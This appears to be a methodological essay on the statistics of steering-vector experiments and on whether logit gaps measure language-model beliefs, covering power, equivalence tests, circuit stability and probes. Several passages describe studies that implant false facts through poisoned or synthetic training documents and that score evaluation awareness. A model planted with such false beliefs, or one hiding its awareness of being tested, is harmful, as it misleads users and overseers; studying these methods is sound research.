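The calculation assumes fresh wordings for every item. If all 200 items share the same five templates, a template with which the vector has a large effect raises the average shift for every item. Suppose the average shift varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a claim about wordings in general, this contributes $0.1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.045, to the standard error. That is about as much as the items contribute, and adding more items does not reduce it. The interval becomes roughly −0.04 to 0.20.

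All these intervals treat the items as a sample from a larger population of questions. If only these 200 matter, perhaps because they are a fixed list of safety questions, there is no sampling error over items. Most researchers want to draw more general conclusions, but the interval applies only to questions written in the same way as the ones tested.

### The smallest shift that would matter

Before measuring, the researcher should decide how large a shift would matter. When the two answers are tied, a shift of 0.08 logits changes the two-way probability by 2 percentage points, but from a baseline gap of 4 logits it changes the probability by only about 0.1 points. A shift this small is probably too little to matter to someone who wants to predict the model's answers, though a researcher tracing a mechanism might care about it.

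Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, adapt the strength of a steering vector to each prompt and call the result "effective" if the gap moves by at least 0.2 in the intended direction. They acknowledge that the shift needed for a meaningful change in behavior "is not well established". They justify the threshold by noting that most interventions that move the gap the right way also cross it. This shows that the threshold excludes few of those cases, but not that a model behaves differently after a shift of 0.2. Even at a tie, a shift of that size changes the probability by only 5 percentage points. In bfloat16, rounding alone can shift a single gap by 0.2.

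Counting the prompts that cross a threshold also hides the average shift. In the invented experiment, a single prompt's shift has a standard deviation of 0.78. If shifts with that spread were normally distributed around an average of zero, 40% of prompts would still move by 0.2 or more in the intended direction, and another 40% would move at least that far in the opposite direction. Becker and colleagues report effectiveness rates of 46% to 59% on ten sets of questions. To interpret those rates, a reader needs to know the share of prompts that moved at least 0.2 in the wrong direction.

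A better threshold would be based on a consequence the researcher cares about. If a change of 5 percentage points in the model's answers would matter, then 0.2 is a reasonable choice for items near a tie, and the paper can give that as the reason. The researcher can also compare the shift with the shift from an intervention whose effect is already known, such as stating the fact in the prompt. Kaplan (2026) does something similar in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuning models on medical advice in which the share of harmful answers is set in advance, from none to all, so that readers can compare a measured change with the change each share produces.

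### Power and what "not significant" means

The interval of −0.01 to 0.17 includes zero, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level. It also includes 0.16, twice the observed shift, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest effect of the vector.

Power is the probability that an experiment gives a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. Miller's formula for the number of independent items needed is, for a paired comparison without sampling noise,

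$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the shift to detect and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the item averages. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. A shift of 0.08 therefore needs $7.85 \times 0.41 / 0.0064$, or about 500 items.

With only 200 items, the power to detect a true shift of 0.08 is 42%, and the smallest shift detectable with 80% power is 0.13. Unlimited wordings per item would only reduce the number of items needed from 500 to about 440. Using a single wording per item raises that number to about 750 but reduces the total number of prompts from 2,500 to 750, so a researcher who can easily write new items may prefer more items with fewer wordings.

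Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 200 items, an average shift has to exceed 0.089 to be significant, so if the true shift is 0.08, every significant positive result will overstate it. Those results would average about 0.12.

Detecting a small average shift often takes a larger sample than researchers expect. In Miller's worked example, it takes 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 percentage points between two models. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for paired and clustered analyses, cites earlier work showing that many standard language test sets are too small to detect the effects that papers claim.

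### Showing that a shift is negligible

Supporting a null claim requires a different test. In an equivalence test, the researcher first sets a margin $\Delta$, usually the smallest shift that would matter, and then tries to reject two hypotheses, that the true shift is at or above $+\Delta$ and that it is at or below $-\Delta$. Rejecting both at the 5% level is the same as finding that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. (It is a 90% interval because each of the two one-sided tests leaves 5% in its own tail.)

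In the example, the 90% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.15. With a margin of 0.2, the researcher can conclude that the average shift is too small to matter. With a margin of 0.1, the test fails, and the data don't support the conclusion that there is a shift or that any shift is too small to matter. The margin has to be fixed in advance, because a researcher who could choose it afterwards could report whichever result was more convenient.

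Showing that a shift is close to zero can also take a lot of data. Showing with 80% power that it lies within ±0.1 would take about 350 items if the true shift were zero, and about 1,000 if it were 0.05.

Kaplan sets the equivalence bounds in advance and, when the test finds no change, reports how large a change the test could have missed. A null test compares two independent samples from the same unchanged model, where the difference should be zero. Each question has six paraphrases, and Kaplan treats the question as the independent unit.

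A finding of no shift may hold only under the conditions tested, as one of Kaplan's results shows. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, its behavior was indistinguishable from that of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. An equivalence test run only with reasoning on would have given a correct result for that setting, but it would have been misleading to apply that result to the model in general.

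### Trying many layers and strengths

Researchers rarely test a vector at only one layer and strength. Suppose the researcher tried eight layers at five strengths and reported the best of the 40 results. If the vector had no effect at any setting and the results were independent, the largest average shift would typically be about 0.10, more than the 0.08 in the example. There would be a 64% chance that at least one setting showed a significant rise. Neighboring layers usually give similar results, which reduces this inflation in practice but doesn't eliminate it.

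Picking the best setting also inflates real effects. If all 40 settings truly raised the gap by 0.08, the best one would show an increase of about 0.18.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 40 tests, the interval around 0.08 widens to [−0.07, 0.23]. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

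Unlike the previous two methods, a sign-flipping test accounts for the similarity between neighboring layers. The researcher randomly keeps or reverses the signs of each item's 40 shifts together, then recalculates the 40 layer averages across items and records the largest, measured in standard errors. After repeating this several thousand times, the researcher checks whether the largest average in the original data, also measured in standard errors, exceeds 95% of the recorded values. The test assumes that if there were no effect, each item's set of shifts would be equally likely to occur with all its signs reversed.

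A researcher can also analyse all conditions in one statistical model. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, treats questions as random effects and language models as fixed effects. When there are only two language models, this reproduces Miller's paired and clustered results. The paper compares six language models on 1,497 shared questions from 14 subjects. A researcher could replace the six models with the baseline and each layer.

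These corrections guard against false positives, but the best of 40 shifts is still too large on average. Choosing the layer and strength on one set of items and then measuring the shift once on a separate set removes this bias. All wordings of an item must be in the same set. This approach can also require fewer items. Detecting a shift of 0.08 with 80% power takes about 1,060 items after a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests, but about 500 fresh items if the layer and strength are already fixed.

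Becker and colleagues' main comparison illustrates the problem. They built vectors from ten sets of questions, tested them on every set, and recorded how often the gap moved in the intended direction. For nine of the ten sets, the headline figure is the highest entry in their table for that set, so the same measurements were used to choose the vector and to score it. The headline figures average 74%, compared with 57% for vectors tested on the set they were built from. Some vectors may work better than others, so the difference may not all be luck.

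The choice also affects the paper's reported average lead of 24.8 points over contrastive activation addition. The lead would fall to about 20 points if that method could also use its best vector for each set.

Kaplan handled the same temptation better. After a preliminary run on seven kinds of behavior, Kaplan picked the two with the clearest shifts, wrote new questions for both, and reported only the results from the new questions.

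### When the finding is a circuit

Researchers also use average shifts to decide which parts of a model belong to a circuit. A typical method estimates how much the logit gap changes when each connection is patched, averages the estimates over many prompts, and keeps the connections with the largest averages. Because these averages are noisy, a connection near the cut-off can enter or leave the circuit when the prompts change.

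To find out how often this happens, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and repeated the whole circuit search on each one. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on up to three tasks. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, the average was 0.799.

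Méloux and colleagues also calculated the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, without the usual fast approximation. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. At that level, averaging over 100 prompts would bring the standard error down to 5% of the mean. With the fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation and the cut-off probably cause much of the instability. In the invented steering experiment, the standard deviation of the item averages is eight times the mean, which is why it needs so many items.

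A better scoring method can make results vary less from one sample of prompts to another. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the circuits found in each. The circuits found with their new scoring method overlapped across samples at least as much as those found with the standard method.

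It did not remove the differences between wordings. When GPT-2 small had to choose between singular and plural verbs, the prompt templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. This seems to conflict with the 0.799 for paraphrases, but Méloux and colleagues compared circuits found from whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits found for single prompts. A circuit averaged over templates can be stable even if it is a mixture that the model doesn't use for any single template.

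Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, a guarantee that the circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset.

### Items that move the wrong way

Many items can move in the opposite direction even when the average shift is significant. In the invented experiment, the average moves towards "Yes", but about 45% of the items would move towards "No" if the shifts follow a normal distribution. Collecting 500 items would let us estimate the average more precisely, but it wouldn't change that percentage.

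*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) measured how often steering moves the logit gap the wrong way in Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each of 36 datasets about an assistant's behavior and personality, Braun built a steering vector from 250 items and tested it on 500 others, using a layer that earlier work had selected. On average over all datasets, the gap shifted in the intended direction, but it moved the wrong way on roughly one-third of the test items. That share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets.

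An average shift can be statistically significant even when many items shift in the opposite direction. If the shifts follow a normal distribution and a third of them are negative, the mean is about 0.43 standard deviations above zero. With 500 items, that is nearly ten standard errors, so the p-value would be tiny.

Braun also built the vectors from seven different versions of the prompts. Every version produced a positive average shift over the 36 datasets, but 29% to 43% of items moved the wrong way, depending on the version. Mostly the same datasets were easy to steer across versions. The shifts of individual items were much less consistent, and for some pairs of versions they were negatively correlated. Whether an item moves the wrong way therefore depends on the vector as well as the item.

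How reliably a steering vector works can be partly predicted from the data used to build it. The vector is an average of activation differences, and when those differences pointed in similar directions, it had a larger average effect and moved fewer items the wrong way. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction approximates the behavior well.

A negative shift on one item can also result from the particular wordings used. In the invented experiment, each item's average shift over five wordings has a standard error of 0.22, so it has to be below about −0.44 to be clearly negative. We would expect about 42 of the 200 items to meet that threshold. If every item had the same true shift of 0.08, differences between wordings would push only about 2 items below −0.44, so most of the 42 really shift in the opposite direction.

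An equivalence test on the average shift also misses item shifts that cancel out. If a vector raised half the gaps by 1 and lowered the other half by 1, the average shift would be zero, and with enough items the vector would pass the test at any margin, even though it changed every gap a good deal. Anyone who claims that an intervention has no effect should therefore also report the standard deviation of the item shifts, and compare it with the standard deviation under random vectors matched for disruption.

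## Checking the gap against other signs of belief

Suppose a steering vector raises the logit gap between "Yes" and "No" by an average of 1 over 500 questions, with a narrow confidence interval, and matched random vectors do not. The vector has made "Yes" more likely relative to "No" after questions of this kind, but it may not have changed what the model takes to be true. Testing 5,000 more questions of the same form wouldn't tell us whether it had. For that we need measurements other than the gap, and some idea of what effects a belief should have.

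### Four standards applied to a gap

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for calling something inside a language model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to varying degrees. The standards are meant for internal activations, but the first three apply to a logit gap with little change.

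Accuracy requires the gap to have the right sign on questions whose answers the model ought to know. This is a weak test because it needs questions with settled answers, and the true answers to those questions are also easy to verify online or believed by most Westerners. A gap that tracked either of those properties instead of truth would score just as well. Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest adding claims that no model could know, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars. If the gap is +1.2 for both "even" and "odd", the model is biased toward yes by about 1.2, and a gap of that size on another question of the same form is little evidence of belief.

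Coherence requires related statements to get compatible answers. If the gap is the log-odds of a proposition $P$, the probabilities of $P$ and its negation must add up to 1, so

$$g(\text{not } P) = -g(P)$$

A researcher can add the two measured gaps and check how far the sum is from zero. If the sum is the same for every item, that suggests a constant bias toward one answer word, which is easy to subtract. If the sum varies widely, the model handles the two forms differently, and no single correction will work. Combined statements allow further tests. With gaps of +1 for $A$ and +2 for $B$, the two-way probabilities are 73% and 88%, so the probability of "$A$ and $B$" must lie between 61% and 73%, which corresponds to a gap between 0.46 and 1.

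Uniformity requires that the gap can be interpreted the same way across subjects. Suppose a model's yes/no bias adds 0.7 to the gap on questions about cities but subtracts 0.5 on questions about arithmetic. After correcting for the bias, a measured gap of 0.3 becomes −0.4 for cities, a lean towards "No", and 0.8 for arithmetic, a lean towards "Yes". Herrmann and Levinstein also see some evidence against uniformity inside models, because Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions for plain and negated statements about cities.

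Use, the standard that a gap cannot meet by itself, requires the model to draw on the belief when producing its output. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a buyer who wants to save money asks whether to choose a $50 record player or a similar one for $75. If changing the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" also changes its recommendation, that is evidence of use. A change in the gap after "Is 75 bigger than 50?" shows only that the intervention affected the answer to that question.

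### Belief as a disposition or as an internal state

On one view, to believe something is to be disposed to answer and act accordingly. Someone who believes that it will rain says so when asked, takes an umbrella and turns down a bet on sunshine. Decision theorists have long inferred people's degrees of belief from choices like these. If belief is such a disposition, a logit gap directly measures part of it.

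Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief need no internal representation, but they doubt that a language model's behavior is enough to go on. One way to get an honest probability from a person is to let her announce a number $x$, then pay her $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the statement is true and $1-x^2$ if it is false. If her actual degree of belief is $q$, she expects to receive

$$q\,\bigl(1-(1-x)^2\bigr) + (1-q)\,(1-x^2)$$

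The slope of this expression in $x$ is $2(q-x)$, so she does best by announcing exactly $q$. The method works because she wants the money, but nobody can pay a language model, and the model's aims are unclear. True beliefs help both a model that tries to inform its user and one that tries to deceive its user, but the two would write different things. They could therefore share a belief and have logit gaps of opposite signs.

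For these reasons Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal state that guides many outputs. The gap for one token pair can't establish such a state, because it may come from an association that affects nothing else. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) defines a belief as any representation of a concept that emerges in the activations in response to an input. This seems too loose, because a model answering a question about the capital of France can represent New York without believing it is the capital. The definition better fits an answer under consideration.

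Part of the case against using behavior as evidence of belief is now out of date. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein described what language models do as quite limited. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) has since tested models' beliefs through programming tasks with tools, rough calculations and debates, which gives the dispositional view far more behavior to draw on. On both views, a single logit gap is still too little evidence, and the same tests can supply more.

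| Test | Agreement with the gap suggests | Disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form answers | The model would give the favored answer without a forced choice | The gap compares answers the model would rarely give |
| Paraphrases, negations, translations | The preference concerns the content | The preference depends on the wording or on one answer word |
| Consequences of the statement | The model connects the statement with its other knowledge | The model has learned an isolated answer |
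| Tasks that depend on the statement | The preference guides what the model does | The model states it without using it, or the task doesn't need it |
| Challenge and self-scrutiny | The preference is stable | The model was following its context, or it gives in to any pressure |
| Probes of activations | The model represents the statement as it represents other true ones | The gap reflects the answer format, or the probe tracks something other than truth |

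### Open answers and other wordings

After training models on false claims, Churina and colleagues checked the models' written answers as well as the gap. They used 52 facts, each in several styles (such as news and forum posts) and question formats. When 10% of the training texts were false, 5–9% of the written answers were the false alternative. This share rose to 27–33% when half the texts were false, and to above 55% when at least 90% were. (The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from half upwards, which doesn't match these figures.) The share of answers that matched neither alternative changed little, so the false answers mostly replaced correct ones. This agrees with the fall in the gap and counts against the idea that the training only confused the models.

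The results in Russian agree less well. After training in English, the models gave fewer correct answers in both languages, but their English answers converged on the false alternative, while their Russian answers more often matched neither the correct answer nor the false one. A model that believes the false claim should give it in any language it knows well. Small models may simply be weaker in Russian, but the English gap alone would have suggested a more complete change in belief.

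A researcher can also score a statement of belief that the model hasn't written, for example to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The researcher inserts a sentence such as "This looks like a test" after each sentence of the model's reasoning and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. This avoids asking the model "Is this a test?", which may plant the idea. The score can rise even if the model never writes that it might be in a test.

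Such a score has the same weakness as a yes/no gap. It may be higher on test prompts than on ordinary requests because the topic or tone of the test prompts makes the sentence more fitting. The score also depends on how readily the model would voice the suspicion in those words. It would help to try several phrasings and to include control sentences that fit the same prompts but mean something else, such as "This sounds like a story". To connect the score with belief, the researcher would need to show that the model's behavior changes with the score.

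### Consequences and behavior

Slocum and colleagues tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and tested how widely each had affected the model. Some were almost believable news items. Others, such as a law of gravity in which the force falls with the cube of distance, contradicted basic knowledge. The researchers compared three methods. The first put the fact in a system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. The second, AlphaEdit, changed selected weights. The third trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as articles and textbook passages, from a world where the fact was true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web texts.

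One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers gave the model tasks that depend on the baking temperature. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and roughly estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which would be higher at 450°F because hotter ovens wear out sooner. A second language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

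False facts introduced through the system prompt or the synthetic documents also affected the model's responses to the tasks and its estimates, except for the most absurd facts. AlphaEdit often installed only one aspect of a fact. The yes/no gap on the edited sentence could look the same for all three methods, so we could not tell from a large gap whether the model had connected the statement with anything else.

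Beliefs about the self are another example. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written from one of six beliefs, such as being capable or incapable. They then gave the models situations with six possible replies, one for each belief. They counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. On kinds of question that were not in the training data, models chose the trained belief on 31–41% of items, compared with 16.7% before training.

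These scores are weaker evidence of belief than they seem. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rise was about 22 percentage points. When Wu and colleagues subtracted each reply's score after a neutral opening, the rise fell to 6.1 points and no longer favored the trained belief in particular. Most of the rise therefore came from the model scoring certain replies higher whatever the situation. That could be only a bias toward a kind of sentence. But a person who thinks she is incapable might also prefer the helpless reply in every situation, so the subtraction may remove some of the belief along with the bias. We can't tell from the scores how much of each it removes.

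The behavior tests better separate the two explanations. Wu and colleagues predicted that models trained to see themselves as incapable would give up more readily, and tested this with factual questions that included an "I don't know" option. Across five sets of trained models, the incapable versions chose that option 6.8 to 15.8 points more often than the capable ones. Without the option, the two versions answered about the same number of questions correctly. On questions that both got right without it, the incapable version chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the capable one when the option was available. In four of the five sets, the other pairs of opposite beliefs changed how often models chose "I don't know" by at most 3.2 points, so a generally gloomy tone doesn't explain the difference. The contrast was smaller in Gemma, where the capability beliefs produced a difference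 of 11.9 points and the other pairs produced differences of 7.4 and 6.2.

Many of the other measures gave less clear results. Models trained towards the belief that they were unlovable did not behave in a clearly distinctive way, conformity did not change, and one measure changed in the opposite direction from the prediction. On ordinary self-report scales, the models' answers became more positive or more negative overall, without distinguishing between the three domains of belief. There is fairly good evidence that the training instilled in the models something like a belief that they were incapable. The evidence for a belief that they were unlovable is much weaker, although the reply scores rose after both kinds of training.

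### Challenge and self-scrutiny

A model given a false fact in a system prompt can act on it but still abandon it when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told their models that recent training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. Models that had the fact only from a system prompt often stopped asserting it, while those trained on synthetic documents mostly continued to, and most also did so through four turns of argument with a second model. In Qwen3-32B, none of four ways of extending the model's reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, consistently reduced belief in the false facts.

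Some tests gave different results for the same model. The model trained on the false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as the error when asked to find the mistake in a text that stated it. There is therefore no single answer to whether the model believes the law. The gap would probably have one sign after a physics problem and the opposite sign after a request for criticism, and both measurements would be correct.

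The test can also mislead when a model gives up a claim under challenge, because a model that agrees with whoever spoke last will give up true statements as easily as false ones. Evaluators should therefore try the same arguments against facts that nobody has altered in the model. If the model gives those up at the same rate, the test has measured compliance rather than belief.

Asking a model for reasons needs a similar control. Churina and colleagues asked their poisoned models to justify the false answers. After 300 training steps or fewer, the models gave coherent explanations, for instance that helium has four protons. After more than 1,000 steps, they still gave the false answers, but their explanations broke down into repetition and fragments. Churina and colleagues take this as a sign that training had changed the models' internal representations and not just their output probabilities.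 But the prompt supplied the answer to justify, and a model can justify an answer it doesn't believe. A better test would compare these explanations with an unpoisoned model's justifications of the same false answers and with the poisoned model's justifications of the true ones.

### Evidence from activations

Probes can show whether a model represents a statement the way it represents other true statements. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on general-knowledge questions and applied it to facts implanted through either synthetic documents or a system prompt. With both methods, the probe mostly classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most absurd claims. Yet the models with the system prompt abandoned the claim when challenged. The probe may have detected what the current context presents as true, as a yes/no gap would. In that case, agreement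 between the probe and the gap is weaker evidence of belief, because both depend on the same prompt.

In a stricter test, researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and searched for any direction in the model's activations that separated the false ones from true statements. They tested each subject with a probe trained on the others. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

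Many of the detected facts had passed the behavioral tests, so on the dispositional view the model believes them, but someone who looks for an internal state may be less sure. Slocum and colleagues point out that a detectable difference need not mean disbelief. Their synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe seems to have used a feature that tracks how normal a text is.

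Probes can also fail in a simpler way, by mishandling negation. Herrmann and Levinstein describe earlier work in which they retested probes that had been over 80% accurate on plain statements. Accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60% when they added negations, even after some training on negated sentences. A probe that disagrees with the gap is evidence against the belief only if the probe passes the same coherence tests.

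Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues directly compared logits with a measure based on hidden states. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions with two competing answers, such as a fact and a false claim in the prompt, and let the models reason before answering. In separate runs on the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x", they replaced the hidden state for "x" with one from the reasoning and checked whether the resulting text named either answer. An answer's "belief dominance" is the share of hidden states that produced text naming it. The researchers correlated the difference in dominance between the two answers with the logit of each answer's first token.

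| Task | Llama: supported answer, rival answer | Gemma: supported answer, rival answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.73, −0.71 | 0.44, −0.36 |
| Ambiguous pronouns | 0.31, −0.38 | 0.32, −0.22 |

Going by the squared correlations, the dominance difference accounts for about half of the variation in the logits at best and 5% at worst. The low figures don't refute either measure. A correlation with the logit gap would be a fairer test than one with a single raw logit, and Llama's dominance scores on the pronoun task lay close together, which limits any correlation. But on these data, neither measure can substitute for the other.

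The paper also reports that strengthening an answer's representation steers the final decision with a success rate of 66.7–85.4%. It counts a trial as a success if the logit gap moved in the intended direction, even if the answer didn't change. The researchers always strengthened the answer the model had not chosen, so the intended direction was normally towards zero. As in the dispute over injected thoughts, an intervention that pulled every gap towards zero would therefore count as a success on both kinds of trial. Strengthening an unrelated concept by the same amount would show how much of the effect is specific to the answer.

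### Do the gaps follow Bayes' rule?

If gaps measure degrees of belief, they should also change sensibly when the language model gets new information. Bigelow and colleagues treat evidence and steering as adding up in log-odds, and so predict sudden changes in behavior. Suppose the prior log-odds of a persona are −4 and the examples in the prompt add 3.5. The language model then gives the persona's answer 38% of the time. Steering that adds 1 raises this to 62%, but without the examples, the same steering raises it only from 1.8% to 4.7%.

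Bigelow and colleagues' formula fit real models very closely, but this doesn't show that the models follow Bayes' rule. The predictions were tested on steering strengths left out of the fit, not on new kinds of belief. The formula also makes the evidence grow in proportion to $N^{1-\alpha}$, which is slower than the number of examples $N$. With independent examples of equal weight, Bayes' rule would make it grow in proportion to $N$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, going from 25 to 100 examples would double the evidence instead of quadrupling it. The slower growth could be a reasonable way to give repetitive examples less weight, or a departure from Bayes' rule that the formula was flexible enough to fit.

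A more direct test would compare two sets of answers from the same model. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$, Bayes' rule requires

$$g(H \mid E) - g(H) = \log\frac{p(E \mid H)}{p(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The researcher gets the left side by asking about $H$ with and without $E$ in the prompt, and the right side by measuring the probability the model gives $E$ when told that $H$ is true and when told that it is false. If the gap rises from −1 to +0.5, the shift is 1.5. If the model gives $E$ a probability of 60% when $H$ is true and 20% when it is false, the shift should be $\log 3$, or about 1.1, so the measured shift is 0.4 too large. An easier check is to present two pieces of evidence in both orders, since the final gap should be the same under Bayes' rule.

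A model that fails such a test may still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein note that philosophers agree less about how beliefs should change over time than about how they should fit together at one moment, and they leave updating out of their four standards. But if a model failed badly, we would have little reason to read the size of a gap as a degree of belief, even if the gap's sign were reliable.

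### What a near tie can mean

A gap near zero looks like a model in two minds, but it can arise in at least four ways.

| Cause | Example | What further measurements would show |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | A fair coin will land heads | Small gaps in every wording, and sensible answers to related questions |
| Ignorance | An obscure village has a railway station | Small or erratic gaps on related questions too, and large shifts after a little evidence |
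| Conflicting cues | The prompt contradicts a fact the model knows | A large gap once one of the cues is gone |
| Unsuitable question | The largest moon of Venus is rocky | Written answers that reject the question (Venus has no moons), often with low answer mass |

The written answers are the best place to start, because they immediately show when a question is unsuitable. They are less reliable as evidence that the model doesn't know something. The models that Wu and colleagues trained to see themselves as incapable often answered "I don't know" to questions they could answer. The researcher should therefore also remove that option and check whether the model gets those questions right.

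The next check is to look at the gap for each wording separately, since an average of zero could come from +0.1 and −0.1 or from +3 and −3. In the second case the model clearly favours one answer for each wording, so "uncertain" would be the wrong description. Negating the question can reveal a different kind of cancellation. If "Is this true?" gives a gap of 0 and "Is this false?" gives +4, the model leans towards "false" by 2, but a bias of 2 towards saying yes hides this in the first question.

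A researcher can detect conflicting cues by removing them one at a time. If a persona has prior log-odds of −4 and the examples add 4, the gap is zero, but it returns to −4 without the examples. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found a similar pattern in their internal measure. On plain factual questions, Gemma's median difference in dominance was 0.45 in favor of the right answer. When the prompt asserted a false answer but told the model to trust its own knowledge, the median fell to −0.01, which on its own might suggest that Gemma had no view.

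Uncertainty and ignorance are the hardest to separate, because a well-informed model and an uninformed one can give the same probability, but the two should respond differently to evidence. Suppose one model has good reason to think a coin is fair, and another treats every possible bias as equally likely. Both have a gap of zero for heads on the next toss. After five heads in a row, the first should stay close to zero, while the second should move to $\log 6$, or about 1.8. A researcher can test factual questions in the same way, by adding a weak hint for "Yes" and, in a separate run, an equally weak hint for "No". Large shifts both ways suggest ignorance if they are larger than the shifts on questions the model is known to understand.
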